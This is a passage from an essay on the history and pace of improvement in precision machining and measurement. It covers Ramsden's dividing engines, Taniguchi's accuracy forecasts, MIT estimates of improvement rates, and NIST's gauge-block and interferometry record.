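Error maps work only for errors that repeat. To test computer correction, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) needed a coordinate measuring machine, which finds the shape of a part by touching it with a probe. They chose one of the most accurate available, built by the Moore Special Tool Company, because its movements repeated to about 25 nanometres (0.000025 mm). According to *Three Dimensional Metrology*, a cheap, inaccurate machine had the most room for improvement, but most such machines also had large random errors, which no map can correct.

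### Where the new accuracy comes from

All these methods take their accuracy from an outside reference. For the plates, that reference is the plane, the only surface that can fit a copy of itself in every position. A lapped screw relies on the average of many contacts, a divided wheel on the full circle, and reversal on the fact that turning an object round changes the sign of its error but not the size. An error map is only as accurate as the reference used to measure the machine. Three plates can be perfectly flat at any size, but geometry cannot supply an absolute size, so making a rod exactly 100 mm long requires a standard of length.

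This explains why errors did not build up from one machine to the next. Makers of planing machines, which cut flat surfaces, scraped the guides of each new machine against a straight edge, so its errors came from that reference and did not add to those of earlier planers. Knight observes in *The Mechanician*, another old workshop manual, that toolmakers use bad tools to produce good ones. A careless worker makes a defective straight edge worse, while a toolmaker finds its defects and removes them.

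It also weakens the loop. Halsey remarks that someone with a scraper and a pot of paint could make flat plates in the wilderness as good as those from the best machine shop in the world. If all precision work were like this, better machines would not make the next ones more accurate. In practice they help indirectly. A well-planed plate needs less scraping, a more repeatable machine is easier to correct, and a better microscope shows smaller mismatches. But doubling the accuracy of a lathe does not automatically double the accuracy of its successor. Someone must also find a better reference, or a finer way to compare the work with it. This is another reason to expect a low φ, the effect of better tools on research effort.

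### Ramsden's dividing engines

The instrument maker Jesse Ramsden used several of these ideas in eighteenth-century London. Sailors needed sextants to measure angles between objects in the sky and work out their longitude from the position of the moon. Each sextant had an arc with hundreds of fine marks, which a craftsman had to cut by hand. In about 1766, Ramsden built a dividing engine to cut the marks, with a wheel 30 inches across, but he was not satisfied with it. His second engine, with a 45-inch wheel, was working by about 1775.

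The second wheel had 2,160 teeth that engaged with a screw. Six turns of the screw moved the wheel by one degree, and a dial on the screw divided each turn into 60 parts of ten arcseconds each. The operator clamped a sextant to the wheel, pressed a treadle to advance it by a fixed amount, drew a line with a sliding cutter and pressed the treadle again.

To make that screw, Ramsden used a small lathe with an existing screw as its guide. His *Description of an Engine for Dividing Mathematical Instruments* (1777) explains that, to fit the wheel's circumference, the new thread had to be about 1 per cent coarser than the guide's. A direct copy would have suited a wheel with about 22 more teeth. Ramsden therefore connected the two screws through gears with 198 and 200 teeth, which stretched the thread by the required amount. By his account, the guide screw was mismatched with this particular wheel,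 though Grace's Guide's *Jesse Ramsden* describes the difference as a 1 per cent error in the guide screw.

Either way, the correction shows how a lathe can cut a screw better suited to a given purpose than its own guide screw. Gears normally pass on the guide screw's error, but Ramsden's cancelled it because he had measured the wheel and knew the size of the discrepancy. The gears could not have corrected an error that varied along the guide screw.

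Ramsden also arranged the engine so that some of its faults did not matter. A frame linked the cutter and the screw to the centre of the wheel, so if the wheel ran slightly off centre, they would move with it and the divisions would still be right. He noted that the socket below the wheel did not need to fit well. This saved him a great deal of work because, according to Grace's Guide, he apparently had to shape the 45-inch wheel with hand-held tools on a wooden lathe, without a large flat plate to check it against.

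Sources agree that the first engine's errors reached about three arcseconds, but they differ on the second. Grace's Guide gives a claimed error of less than one arcsecond, and the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Ramsden, Jesse* (2008) gives less than half an arcsecond. The improvement was at least threefold or at least sixfold, depending on the source. Part of it came from the second engine's larger wheel. Three arcseconds at the rim of the first wheel is about 0.0055 mm, and one arcsecond at the rim of the second is about 0.0028 mm, so workmanship twice as good could make the angles three times as accurate.

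The half-arcsecond figure for the engine seems doubtful, because Ramsden would have had little reason to divide observatory circles by hand if the engine had been that accurate. According to Chapman (2004), in *Ramsden, Jesse*, the engine could not divide large astronomical circles accurately enough, so Ramsden continued to divide them by hand. He split each circle into halves and thirds, checked each part repeatedly with microscopes, and recorded the remaining errors so that astronomers could allow for them. A full circle took about 150 days. These instruments reduced the errors of precision astronomy from between one and two arcseconds to about half an arcsecond.

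The gain in speed was much larger than the gain in accuracy. According to Chapman, a semi-skilled worker could divide a sextant on the engine in 30 minutes, while a master working by hand took about 30 hours and was less accurate. Cooper, on the blog of the *Journal of the History of Ideas*, writes that the hand method took weeks of skilled labour. Even the lower estimate makes the engine 60 times as fast. By 1789 Ramsden had divided more than a thousand sextants, and other makers could build similar engines because the Commissioners of Longitude had paid him to publish the design and teach it. The engine surpassed earlier tools only once, when Ramsden made its wheel and screw, and every sextant divided on it after that was a copy.

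For a second type of engine, which divided straight scales, Ramsden needed a more accurate screw and could not rely on a circle to check it. He reused the large wheel and driving screw from the design of the circular engine. A steel band wound on the wheel's hub pulled the slide that carried the cutting tool. To set the length, Ramsden marked two dots exactly five inches apart on the slide and watched them through a microscope. He trimmed the hub by trial and error until 600 turns of the driving screw moved the slide by exactly the distance between the dots. Chapman puts the accuracy of the finished engine at one four-thousandth of an inch, or about 0.006 mm.

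### Feynman's shrinking workshop

In a 1959 lecture, the physicist Richard Feynman imagined a workshop that built a quarter-size copy of itself, which then built a quarter-size copy of its own, and so on. An operator would control the small tools remotely, through mechanical hands that copied the operator's movements on a smaller scale. After six steps, the tools would be about 1/4,000 of full size. Feynman proposed making a billion lathes at that scale, which together would use less than 2 per cent of the material in one ordinary lathe. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes the lecture at length.

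Feynman saw that simply copying tools at smaller and smaller scales would fail. A pantograph, a set of jointed arms that reproduces a movement at a different size, has some looseness in its joints. If each pantograph makes a smaller one, the looseness grows relative to the size of the arms, until the last one only shakes. So the operator would have to stop at every scale and make the tools more accurate. In Feynman's example, a small lathe has an irregular lead screw, and the operator laps it with reversible nuts until it is as accurate for its size as the original.

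To keep the same relative accuracy at 1/4,000 of the size, the chain would have to reduce the error by a factor of 4,000. Suppose the full-size lathe makes a part 100 mm long with an error of 0.01 mm, or one part in 10,000. At 1/4,000 of the size the part is 0.025 mm long, so the same error would be two-fifths of its length. An error of one part in 10,000 would be 0.0000025 mm, about ten times the width of an atom.

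In practice, engineers mostly took other routes to small machines. Groups at Berkeley and MIT built tiny silicon motors in the late 1980s using chip lithography, not a series of shrinking lathes. Feynman also pointed out that two large machines can never be exactly the same size, but a machine 100 atoms high needs to be right only to within half an atom, or 0.5 per cent, to match another exactly. At that size the atom is the outside reference, because the machine's height must be a whole number of atoms.

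## How fast accuracy improved, 1770 to today

In 1983 the Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi published a chart of the best achievable machining accuracy over time. It plots errors on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step is a factor of ten, so a technology that improves by the same percentage each year follows a straight line. Zhang, Yan and Kuriyagawa (2019), in *Manufacturing technologies toward extreme precision*, describe the chart as the Moore's law of machining, after the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

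The chart has one line for each of three classes of process. Normal machining uses ordinary lathes and milling machines to make parts for cars and aircraft. Precision machining, which includes diamond turning, makes optical discs and X-ray mirrors. Ultraprecision machining shapes electronic devices with beams of atoms, ions, electrons or light. The errors range from micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre) to nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre).

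"Accuracy" on such charts can include both scatter and constant error. *Basic Ideas about Ultraprecision Machinings* (Kaneeda and Nishioka, 2006) reproduces a chart that adds the two, so a highly repeatable machine with a large constant error still rates poorly on it.

### A factor of ten every twenty years

The usual figure for the pace comes from a 1980 academic analysis cited in Swyt's *Length and Dimensional Measurements at NIST* (2001). The analysis found that the tolerances each class of process could achieve shrank about tenfold every twenty years. At that rate, accuracy (one divided by the error) rises about 12 per cent a year (10^(1/20) ≈ 1.122), and the error halves about every six years.

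Dennis Swyt of NIST's Precision Engineering Division had earlier surveyed American manufacturers' needs. In *Challenges to NIST in Dimensional Metrology*, Swyt (1992) gives a threefold improvement in accuracy every ten years, which is also about 12 per cent a year, with a halving time of 6.3 years. Swyt credits the trend to Taniguchi's 1983 paper, so the close agreement is not independent confirmation.

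The survey also contains separate evidence from industry. In 1980 the best normal production machining was accurate to 5 µm, and by about 1990 the Cross Company had designed a system for car parts to hold a bore to 1.5 µm. That is a halving time of just under six years, although a design target is weaker evidence than a measured part. Makers of magnetic heads for disk drives improved faster, from 50 µm in 1980 to 10 µm by the late 1980s. Chipmakers improved more slowly. They allowed 80 nm of misalignment between layers in the early 1990s and expected to allow 40 nm by 2000. Some of these rates are faster than Taniguchi's and some are slower, but the examples come from the most demanding customers, and Swyt was arguing that NIST needed better laboratories to keep up with them.

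Over a longer period, Swyt's own figures for normal machining don't support the tenfold rate. In the 2001 paper, achievable tolerances fall from about 10 µm in 1920–1940 to under 1 µm from 1980 onwards. Even over just the 40 years from 1940 to 1980, a tenfold fall gives a halving time of 12 years. Measured from 1930, the middle of the first period, to 1990, the halving time is 18 years, or about 4 per cent a year. Ultraprecision work comes closer to the tenfold rate. Its tolerances fell from about 1 µm to between 1 and 10 nm by 2001, halving about every seven to ten years.

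### Milling machines and computer chips

A group at MIT took a different approach and collected performance figures for 28 technologies. For each one, Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, use the equation:

q = q₀ exp(k(t − t₀))

Here q is performance in year t, q₀ is performance in a starting year t₀, and k is the improvement rate. Performance doubles every 0.693/k years. For milling machines k is 0.034, or 3.4 per cent a year, so their performance doubles about every 20 years.

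The 3.4 per cent annual rate for milling machines combines power and accuracy. Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, list the performance measure as average horsepower divided by total accuracy in millimetres. A 10-horsepower machine accurate to 0.02 mm scores 500, and either doubling its power or halving its error would raise the score to 1,000. If milling machines became more powerful over the period, their accuracy must have improved by less than 3.4 per cent a year.

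Over the 73 years covered by the milling data, from 1939 to 2012, the fitted rate multiplies the score by about 12, whereas Taniguchi's rate would multiply accuracy by more than 4,000. Much of this gap probably comes from the difference between machines that factories buy and the best results anyone can achieve. The MIT rate is close to the 4 per cent a year that Swyt's long-run figures imply for normal machining, which suggests that 12 per cent is too high for ordinary metal cutting over most of the twentieth century.

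The MIT rate has its own weaknesses. There are only six data points for milling, and the method drops any machine that did not beat all earlier ones. Where a series was long enough, the researchers also fitted only the points after 1976, so the milling rate may rest on fewer than six machines.

The same data allow a comparison with chips and with photolithography, the process that prints circuits onto them.

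| Technology | Performance measure | Years | Data points | Rate k, per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | power per kilogram | 1881–1993 | 11 | 3.1% | 22 years |
| Milling machines | horsepower divided by accuracy in mm | 1939–2012 | 6 | 3.4% | 20 years |
| Photolithography | area printed per hour divided by accuracy | 1962–1986 | 11 | 24% | 2.9 years |
| Processor chips | transistors per chip | 1972–2006 | 12 | 36.3% | 1.9 years |
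| Memory chips | transistors per chip | 1959–2007 | 20 | 43.2% | 1.6 years |

*Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (Barry, Triulzi and Magee, 2017) includes a table of 28 technologies, of which only electric motors improved more slowly than milling machines. Processor chips improved more than ten times as fast as milling machines, but this exaggerates the difference in accuracy, because the number of transistors depends on area. Halving the width of every feature fits four times as many transistors into the same space. If all the growth in transistors per chip had come from smaller features, their width would have shrunk by about 18 per cent a year, half the published rate for processor chips. The true figure is lower because chips also got bigger.

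Computing speed gains even more from smaller features. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), computations per second in a given volume rise with the cube of the factor by which features shrink. Switching time falls in proportion to transistor length, and more transistors fit into each unit of area. A 10 per cent reduction in feature size therefore improves performance by over 33 per cent. On the MIT measure, a milling machine that becomes 10 per cent more accurate scores only 10 per cent higher.

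Photolithography is a fairer comparison for milling, because the measure for each divides a machine's capacity for work by its error. Photolithography machines still improved about seven times as fast as milling machines, though the photolithography data cover only 24 of the 73 years in the milling data.

One possible reason is that the parts of a machine tool depend heavily on each other. A more powerful motor, for example, also produces more heat and vibration. Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, describe models in which a technology improves more slowly when a change to one component affects many others. The Japanese machine builder Matsuura counts roughly 20,000 parts in a machine tool and warns that one imprecise part can greatly harm the whole machine. This explanation is plausible, but chips are also complex, and the difference in rates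 alone can't confirm it.

Taniguchi's 12 per cent is unexceptional among technologies in general. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), a later paper from the MIT group, uses patent citations to predict rates for 1,757 technologies. The average is 19 per cent a year, but the fastest technologies raise the average, and more than 60 per cent of the technologies improve by less than 12.5 per cent. According to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, the predictions range from 2 per cent for a group of hair-removal and wrinkle treatments to 216 per cent for a type of information-exchange system.

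### The forecasts for 2000 and 2020

Taniguchi's chart also allows a test, because its lines extended well beyond 1983. The table combines Swyt's 1992 figures for 1980 and 2000 with the 2020 values that Zhang and colleagues take from the chart.

| Class | 1980 | Forecast for 2000 | Forecast for 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7,500 nm | 1,000 nm | 200 nm |
| Precision | 75 nm | 10 nm | 5 nm |
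| Ultraprecision | 5 nm | under 1 nm | 0.3 nm |

Even the forecasts fall short of a tenfold improvement every twenty years. Normal machining was forecast to improve 7.5-fold by 2000 and then fivefold by 2020. Precision machining was forecast to improve 7.5-fold by 2000 and then only twofold by 2020. Small differences may come from how each author read the chart, but the slowdown in precision machining is too large to explain that way.

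Normal machining seems to have roughly kept pace with the forecasts for a while, at least on the best machines. *Development of a High Precision Machining Center and its Motion Accuracy* (Oshita, Otsubo and colleagues, 2009) reported a moulded lens with a roundness of 0.53 µm. A steady line between the forecasts for 2000 and 2020 gives 0.49 µm for 2009. However, roundness on a small lens is easier to achieve than accuracy in every dimension of a large part.

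Ordinary workshops are further behind. DF Precision Machinery, a specialist firm quoted in the trade magazine Machinery Market, hoped its new grinding machine would have a working surface flat to within 2 µm. It achieved 1.2 µm, which the firm said "far exceeded our ambitious target" but is still six times the 0.2 µm forecast for 2020. The firm also grinds columns 600 mm long to a straightness of 0.5 µm, better than one part in a million.

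Zhang and colleagues judge Taniguchi's forecasts very close to the state of the art in 2019, especially for ultraprecision work, but this is hard to reconcile with their own figures for cutting and grinding. They put shape accuracy at under 100 nm for diamond cutting and about 100 nm for ultraprecision grinding, whereas Taniguchi forecast 5 nm for precision machining. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California already had a diamond-turning system accurate to about 25 nm in the 1980s. Diamond turning can't have become less accurate since then, so the 100 nm figure is presumably for typical work and the 25 nm figure for a single exceptional machine.

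Manufacturers get much closer to 5 nm by polishing. They measure the surface, polish the high spots and measure again, much as Whitworth's fitters did with a scraper. The 2.4-metre mirror of the Hubble Space Telescope has an error of 8 nm, and each lens in a deep-ultraviolet lithography machine can have an error of only about 2 nm. These are root-mean-square errors, a kind of average over the surface, so the error at the worst points is larger. Counting polishing as machining therefore makes the forecast look much better, but partly because the polishing figures are averages.

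The 0.3 nm error forecast for ultraprecision work is about the spacing between atoms in a crystal. Each mirror in the newest lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, must be accurate to about 0.1 nm. An atom is 0.1 to 0.2 nm across, so a mirror can meet this requirement only as an average over many atoms. The circuits these machines print are less accurate, with layers that line up to about 1 nm, three times the forecast error. Chipmakers allowed 80 nm in the early 1990s, so the error has still halved about every five years. The true rate was probably a little slower, because the 80 nm was a tolerance, and a machine's error is usually smaller than the tolerance.

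Accuracy to a nanometre is also less impressive on a small object than on a large one. In the early 1990s, chipmakers allowed an error of 50 nm on lines 500 nm wide, or one part in ten, whereas Wilkinson's 50-inch cylinder was accurate to about one part in 1,000. Kaneeda and Nishioka define ultraprecision as about one part in a million, whatever the size of the object. By that standard, DF Precision Machinery's ground columns qualify but the chip lines don't, which reverses their order on Taniguchi's chart.

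### Is the pace rising?

On a logarithmic chart of error, acceleration would appear as a line that falls more and more steeply. Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) found in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* that a straight line fitted the data well for each of the 28 technologies they studied. For milling machines, R² was 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit.

A technology can accelerate a lot and still have a high R². If its growth rate doubled steadily over the period, six evenly spaced measurements with no noise would give an R² of 0.99 for a straight line. If the growth rate rose fivefold, R² would still be 0.96, the same as for milling. Slowdowns of the same size would give the same values. The milling data are therefore consistent with a constant growth rate, or with one that rose or fell a lot.

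The nineteenth-century points clearly do not lie on Taniguchi's line. Extending the line back from 7.5 µm in 1980, at tenfold every twenty years (about 12 per cent a year), gives an error of 7.5 kilometres for parts from Maudslay's lathe in 1800. The actual error was roughly 0.1 mm. Machining accuracy must have improved much more slowly than 12 per cent a year for most of that time, so if the rate did reach 12 per cent in the late twentieth century, improvement had accelerated.

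When this happened depends on which early figures we choose. Swyt's 2001 paper gives two tolerances for about 1917, a common one of ±50 µm and one of 6.25 µm for a high-accuracy part. The table shows how long the error took to halve with each choice. The other figures it uses are Maudslay's 0.1 mm for 1800, 5 µm for 1980 and 1.5 µm for 1990 from Swyt's survey, and the lens for 2009.

| Period | Halving time with 50 µm in 1917 | Halving time with 6.25 µm in 1917 |
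|---|---|---|
| 1800–1917 | about 120 years | about 30 years |
| 1917–1980 | about 20 years | about 200 years |
| 1980–1990 | about 6 years | about 6 years |
| 1990–2009 | about 13 years | about 13 years |

Machining accuracy seems to improve faster and faster for almost two centuries if we use the common tolerance. If we use the high-accuracy tolerance, it improves steadily until 1917, barely changes for 60 years and then improves sharply. Neither trend is reliable, because "normal" machining changed meaning. *Metrological Issues in Precision-Tolerance Manufacturing* (Swyt, 1993) gives 20 µm as the limit of normal machining in the 1970s. That is looser than the high-accuracy tolerance of 1917 because it describes routine production, while the 1917 figure describes special work.

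The eighteenth-century starting point is just as uncertain. Boulton's comparison with an old shilling implies an error of about 1.3 mm in Wilkinson's cylinder, while Kaneeda and Nishioka say Wilkinson's machine brought the error below 0.1 mm. Between Wilkinson's machine and Johansson's gauge blocks, which reached 0.001 mm in about 1900, the error halved every 12 years starting from Boulton's figure, or every 19 years starting from theirs.

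Tracking the most accurate work by any process gives a smoother record, but the process changes along the way. The error halved about every 15 years from Maudslay's lathe to Johansson's blocks, about every 17 years from the blocks to diamond turning in the 1980s, and about every eight years from there to chip lithography in the 2020s. The apparent acceleration in the last period coincides with a change from cutting metal to printing with light. In Swyt's figures for 1980, ultraprecision processes were 1,500 times as accurate as normal machining. If normal machining improved tenfold every 20 years, it would need more than 60 years to make up that difference, so switching from one type of process to the other adds decades of apparent progress at once.

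The fast decade in the 1980s appears whichever tolerance we use for 1917, and it coincides with the move to computer control. According to NIST, traditional methods such as turning, milling and grinding changed gradually until computer control brought an "accelerated trend" towards speed, flexibility and precision. Computers could also apply error maps, as NIST had done with coordinate measuring machines in the 1970s. The electronics came from outside the machine-tool trade, so the burst, if real, was not self-sustaining acceleration. If the lens of 2009 is a fair guide, the pace later slowed.

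## Measurement as a limit

A toolmaker who changes a machine has to find out whether the change helped. If the workshop's gauge has a constant error, the workshop can't detect it from its own readings, however alike the parts become. Random errors in the gauge do less harm because the workshop can average them out, but detecting an improvement one-tenth the size of the gauge's random error takes several hundred readings.

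A loop therefore cannot keep improving what it cannot measure, because nobody can tell the good changes from the bad ones.

Swyt describes how this problem reaches NIST. A manufacturer makes a part to a tight tolerance, measures it with one of the best instruments on the market and finds it acceptable. The customer measures the same part with an identical instrument and rejects it. Both sets of readings are repeatable, so measuring again doesn't resolve the dispute. The two firms need a reference whose uncertainty is much smaller than the difference between their measurements.

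### The chain of gauges

An imperfect gauge reduces the tolerance available to the maker. If a designer allows an error of 50 µm either way and the gauge has an uncertainty of 25 µm, the inspector can be sure only of parts that measure within 25 µm of the target, so the maker loses half the tolerance. If the uncertainty is 10 µm, the inspector can accept parts that measure within 40 µm of the target.

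Hamilton's *Gages, Gaging and Inspection* (1918) gives figures for this trade-off from "one prominent concern". The company required gauges to be within 0.0001 inch for parts with a tolerance of 0.0005 inch either way, and within 0.0005 inch for parts with a tolerance of 0.002 inch, so the gauge was four or five times as accurate as the part had to be. Swyt treats this ratio as the requirement of the time, but Hamilton says that some other makers held all their gauges to 0.0001 inch, whatever the part.

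The same reasoning applies to whatever checks the gauge. If each link is five times more accurate than the one before, a part with a tolerance of 2.5 µm needs a workshop gauge accurate to 0.5 µm. The testing laboratory that checks the gauge needs a standard accurate to 0.1 µm, and the national laboratory that checks the standard must measure to 0.02 µm. Over three links, a ratio of four multiplies to 64 and a ratio of five to 125, so the national laboratory's error must be about a hundredth of the part's tolerance. Halving the tolerance on the part means halving the error at every link.

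In 1917 the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), at the top of the calibration chain, could calibrate gauge blocks only to between 0.5 and 1 µm. That was roughly good enough for the common tolerance of 50 µm, but some manufacturers now wanted tolerances of 2.5 µm, which required calibrations 20 to 40 times better.

### The American record

Swyt gives two long series of the bureau's best measurements, one for metre scales (bars with fine lines ruled across them) and one for short gauge blocks. The table shows the implied yearly improvement in accuracy for each interval.

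| Object | Interval | Uncertainty at start | Uncertainty at end | Improvement per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metre scales | 1904–1960 | 0.25 µm | 0.25 µm | none | – |
| Metre scales | 1960–2000 | 0.25 µm | 0.08 µm | 2.9% | 24 years |
| Gauge blocks | 1917–1922 | 0.75 µm | 0.075 µm | 58% | 1.5 years |
| Gauge blocks | 1922–1935 | 0.075 µm | 0.025 µm | 8.8% | 8 years |
| Gauge blocks | 1935–2000 | 0.025 µm | 0.008 µm | 1.8% | 40 years |

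For 56 years the metre scales did not improve, mainly because observers could read the lines on the bureau's metre bar no more clearly than before. The gauge blocks improved throughout, but more and more slowly. The 58 per cent rate comes from a single change of method, and spreading that improvement over the years since the bureau opened in 1901 reduces the rate to about 12 per cent. Even with the lower figure, the rates fall from each interval to the next.

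Swyt warns that the figures changed meaning over the century. The bureau at first gave no estimate of error, then a maximum likely error, then an "accuracy" and finally an uncertainty, so nobody can put all the figures on the same scale. The metre-scale figure for 1904–1960 describes how well repeated comparisons agreed. The later figures are expanded uncertainties, ranges that contain the true value about 95 per cent of the time.

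This could matter for the slowdown in gauge blocks. If the 1935 figure described a range only half as wide as the modern kind, its modern equivalent would be 0.05 µm. The improvement in accuracy would then have barely slowed, from 3.2 per cent a year before 1935 to 2.9 per cent after. Improvement before 1922 would still have been much faster.

Swyt also writes in one place that the bureau had already reached 0.025 µm by 1922. Both figures appear to come from the original report, *Interference Methods for Standardizing and Testing Precision Gage Blocks* (Peters and Boyd, 1922). Measurements of one block on the same day agreed to 0.025 µm, which is a measure of repeatability. Comparisons between different blocks showed errors of up to 0.07 µm, which is closer to a measure of accuracy.

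### Measuring with light

The tenfold gain by 1922 came from interferometry, which measures length using the wavelength of light. Visible light has a wavelength between 0.4 and 0.7 µm. Two beams from the same source reinforce each other when they meet in step and cancel when the crests of one meet the troughs of the other. A very small difference in the distances the beams have travelled can therefore turn a bright spot dark.

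To compare two gauge blocks, Peters and Boyd stood them side by side on a flat surface and rested a glass plate across the top at a slight tilt. Some light reflected from the underside of the glass and some from the steel below. Because light crosses the air gap twice, a new dark band appeared each time the gap grew by half a wavelength, or about 0.3 µm for yellow helium light. If the blocks were the same height, the bands on one lined up with the bands on the other. If the second band on one block lined up with the fourth on the other, the heights differed by two half-wavelengths, or 0.6 µm. An observer who could judge a tenth of the spacing between bands could detect a height difference of 0.03 µm.

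Finding the length of a single block is harder, because it requires knowing how many wavelengths fit along it. For one 1-inch block, the distance there and back was 86,802.793 wavelengths of a particular neon light. The interference pattern gave only the fraction, 0.793. Peters and Boyd worked out the whole number by measuring the fractions for six other colours and finding the only length close to an inch that fitted all seven. Similarly, a number that leaves 2 when divided by 5 and 3 when divided by 7 could be 17, 52 or 87, but if a rough measurement puts it between 10 and 20, it must be 17.

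The older method had three main sources of error. Peters and Boyd put the error from imperfect ruled lines at up to 0.2 µm. Using microscopes to transfer a length from those lines to the flat ends of a standard block could add 0.5 µm, and comparing other blocks with that standard by mechanical contact could add another 0.5 µm. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which here is 0.73 µm. This is close to Swyt's figure of 0.75 µm for the early calibrations.

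A better metal bar would have done little about this. Platinum-iridium keeps a bar stable, but it does not help an observer find the exact middle of a line scratched on it. Even perfect lines would have reduced the combined error only to 0.71 µm, because the other two steps would have remained. Using light avoided all three steps, since a block could be measured from one flat face to the other.

The wavelength of light was an outside reference that any laboratory could reproduce from the same gas. By 1893 the American physicist Albert Michelson had found that 1,553,164.5 wavelengths of red cadmium light fit into a metre, and a separate French measurement in 1907 agreed to one part in 16 million. Michelson, and later George Harrison, also used light when ruling gratings, which are mirrors marked with very fine lines.

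After 1922 the blocks themselves became a major limit. Peters and Boyd found that even carefully selected blocks departed from flat and parallel by about 0.13 µm on average. The 1-inch block in the example was 0.037 µm longer on one side than the other, so it had no single length to measure more finely than that. Ted Doiron writes in NIST's *Methods for Standardizing and Testing Precision Gage Blocks* that the most accurate measurements of blocks have not changed dramatically in 70 years, and that the shape of the faces is a major reason.

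### Three definitions of the metre

Until 1960 the metre was the distance between two lines on a platinum-iridium bar in a vault near Paris. An international conference then redefined it as about 1.65 million wavelengths of light from krypton-86. Since 1983 it has been the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second. This definition fixes the speed of light, so a laboratory that measures a laser's frequency against an atomic clock can calculate the laser's wavelength by dividing the speed of light by that frequency.

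Light was used to measure gauge blocks for about 40 years before it replaced the bar for measuring metre scales. Part of the reason for the delay is that a lamp emits a narrow spread of wavelengths instead of one. Over an inch this hardly matters, but over a metre the waves drift out of step and the interference bands blur. The bureau worked on purer sources, and in 1947 it produced single-isotope mercury and proposed its light as the international standard.

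The new definitions improved the unit far more than they improved the measurement of objects. Swyt estimates that the first transfer of a length from the metre bar was uncertain by about 2 µm. Krypton lamps reduced the uncertainty of the metre to 0.004 µm and stabilised lasers to 0.000025 µm, an 80,000-fold improvement in all. Metre scales improved only about threefold between 1960 and 2000.

Air accounts for some of the difference. It slows light by an amount that depends on temperature, pressure and humidity, and the standard formula for correcting this is uncertain by about 0.05 µm over a metre. Even with a perfect laser, measurements made in air would still have that uncertainty.

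Finding the edges of an object is another difficulty. *New Concepts of Precision Dimensional Measurement for Modern Manufacturing* (Swyt, 1991) explains how a laser measures a machine's movement. A mirror is mounted on the moving part, and every half-wavelength of travel takes the light through one cycle of bright and dark. Electronics count the cycles and divide them into steps as small as 1.5 nm. But the laser tracks the mirror, not the object, so the machine also needs a probe to locate the object's edges.

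Suppose the probe always registers a surface 0.1 µm before reaching it. If it measures from the left edge of one feature to the left edge of another, both readings shift the same way and the error cancels. If it measures the width of a block, it registers both sides early, so the block appears 0.2 µm too wide. Swyt gives typical uncertainties for a contact probe of 0.2 µm for the spacing between features and 0.5 µm for the width of one, and a better definition of the metre changes neither figure.

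### Whitworth's millionth of an inch

Whitworth's measuring machine shows the difference between detecting a small change and knowing a length. According to the Institution of Mechanical Engineers' *Objects of Engineering*, the machine compared an object with a standard bar, which the operator placed between two sliding bars with flat ends. The operator relied on touch instead of sight.

The Royal Society's *Millionth measuring machine* quotes an 1877 book about Whitworth's machine, which calls it "rather a machine for comparison than for simple measurement". If the standard inch bar is 20 millionths of an inch too long, a copy that matches it to within one millionth will be between 19 and 21 millionths too long. The operator can detect a difference of a millionth of an inch between the two bars but still doesn't know the copy's true length to better than 20 millionths.

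Even Whitworth's claim to detect a millionth of an inch is doubtful. An inch of steel grows by about 13 millionths of an inch for each degree Celsius, so a copy only a tenth of a degree warmer than the standard will seem more than a millionth too long. The Science Museum Group's *Micrometer type mechanical comparator* calls the claim exaggerated for this reason and adds that Britain's National Physical Laboratory has shown it to be untrue. Whitworth made a different model for ordinary workshops. The Science Museum Group's *Whitworth's workshop length measuring machine* describes it as accurate to 1/40,000 of an inch (0.6 µm), which is 25 times coarser than a millionth.

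The machine could still be very useful for copying standards of length, as the 1877 book recommends. Workshops with copies of the same bar can make parts that fit each other even if the bar is slightly wrong. The error matters when their parts have to fit parts made by someone whose standard came from elsewhere.

### Did measurement stop progress or follow demand?

A long period with little improvement in measurement may mean that toolmakers were stuck, or that they had no use for anything better. In 1917 they were stuck, because most new gauge blocks had errors of 0.25 µm or less, but the contact instruments that checked them could be wrong by 0.5 µm. The First World War made the problem urgent by cutting off the supply of blocks from Europe, and the US Army's Ordnance Department paid for the bureau to make 50 sets of its own.

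Peters and Boyd began work on the optical method in December 1917, and Peters presented it to American engineers a year later. Two workers were soon testing about 30,000 gauges a year. The bureau solved the problem quickly because Michelson had done the basic science a quarter of a century earlier. Without his work, it might have taken much longer.

The slow gains after 1935 look more like a response to weak demand. In 1935, the 10 µm tolerance of normal machining was 400 times the uncertainty of the best gauge-block calibrations. By 2000, the ratio had fallen to about 100. Machining had improved faster than measurement, which would have been difficult if measurement had been limiting it. Doiron adds that industry in the early twentieth century did not need blocks as flat as the best ones. The number of firms that needed such accuracy grew later, and private laboratories now routinely make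 measurements that once required a national laboratory.

However, demand depends partly on measurement. A designer has little reason to specify a tolerance that nobody can check, so poor measurement can hide demand for tighter tolerances. This makes the metre scales hard to classify. Few makers of metre-long parts seem to have needed more than the bureau could offer before 1960, but they might have asked for more if it had been available.

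Chipmaking shows that progress can continue for some time without accurate measurement. In the late 1990s the American chip industry wanted to control the width of a transistor's gate to within 20 nm. NIST's standard for line widths on masks, the patterned plates from which chips are printed, was uncertain by 36 nm. Masks are usually four or five times as large as the printed circuit, so this corresponds to between 7 and 9 nm on the chip, which is only two or three times better than the tolerance instead of a hundred times. The industry's own target for its measuring instruments was 4 nm, but this was a target for repeatability, or how closely repeated readings of the same width agree. A factory can keep shrinking its circuits if its readings are consistent, even if they are wrong. But a supplier and a customer who got different readings for the same line needed to know its true width, and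 NIST developed its mask standards to settle such disputes.

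## Ruling engines, 1880 to 1970: one loop followed through its generations

A diffraction grating is a mirror with thousands of parallel, evenly spaced grooves that separate light into its wavelengths. Physicists worked out much of the structure of atoms from light that gratings had separated, and astronomers use them to study the Sun and stars. A machine called a ruling engine cuts the grooves. Its diamond point draws one groove across the blank mirror, a screw moves the mirror forward by less than a ten-thousandth of an inch, and the diamond draws the next groove.

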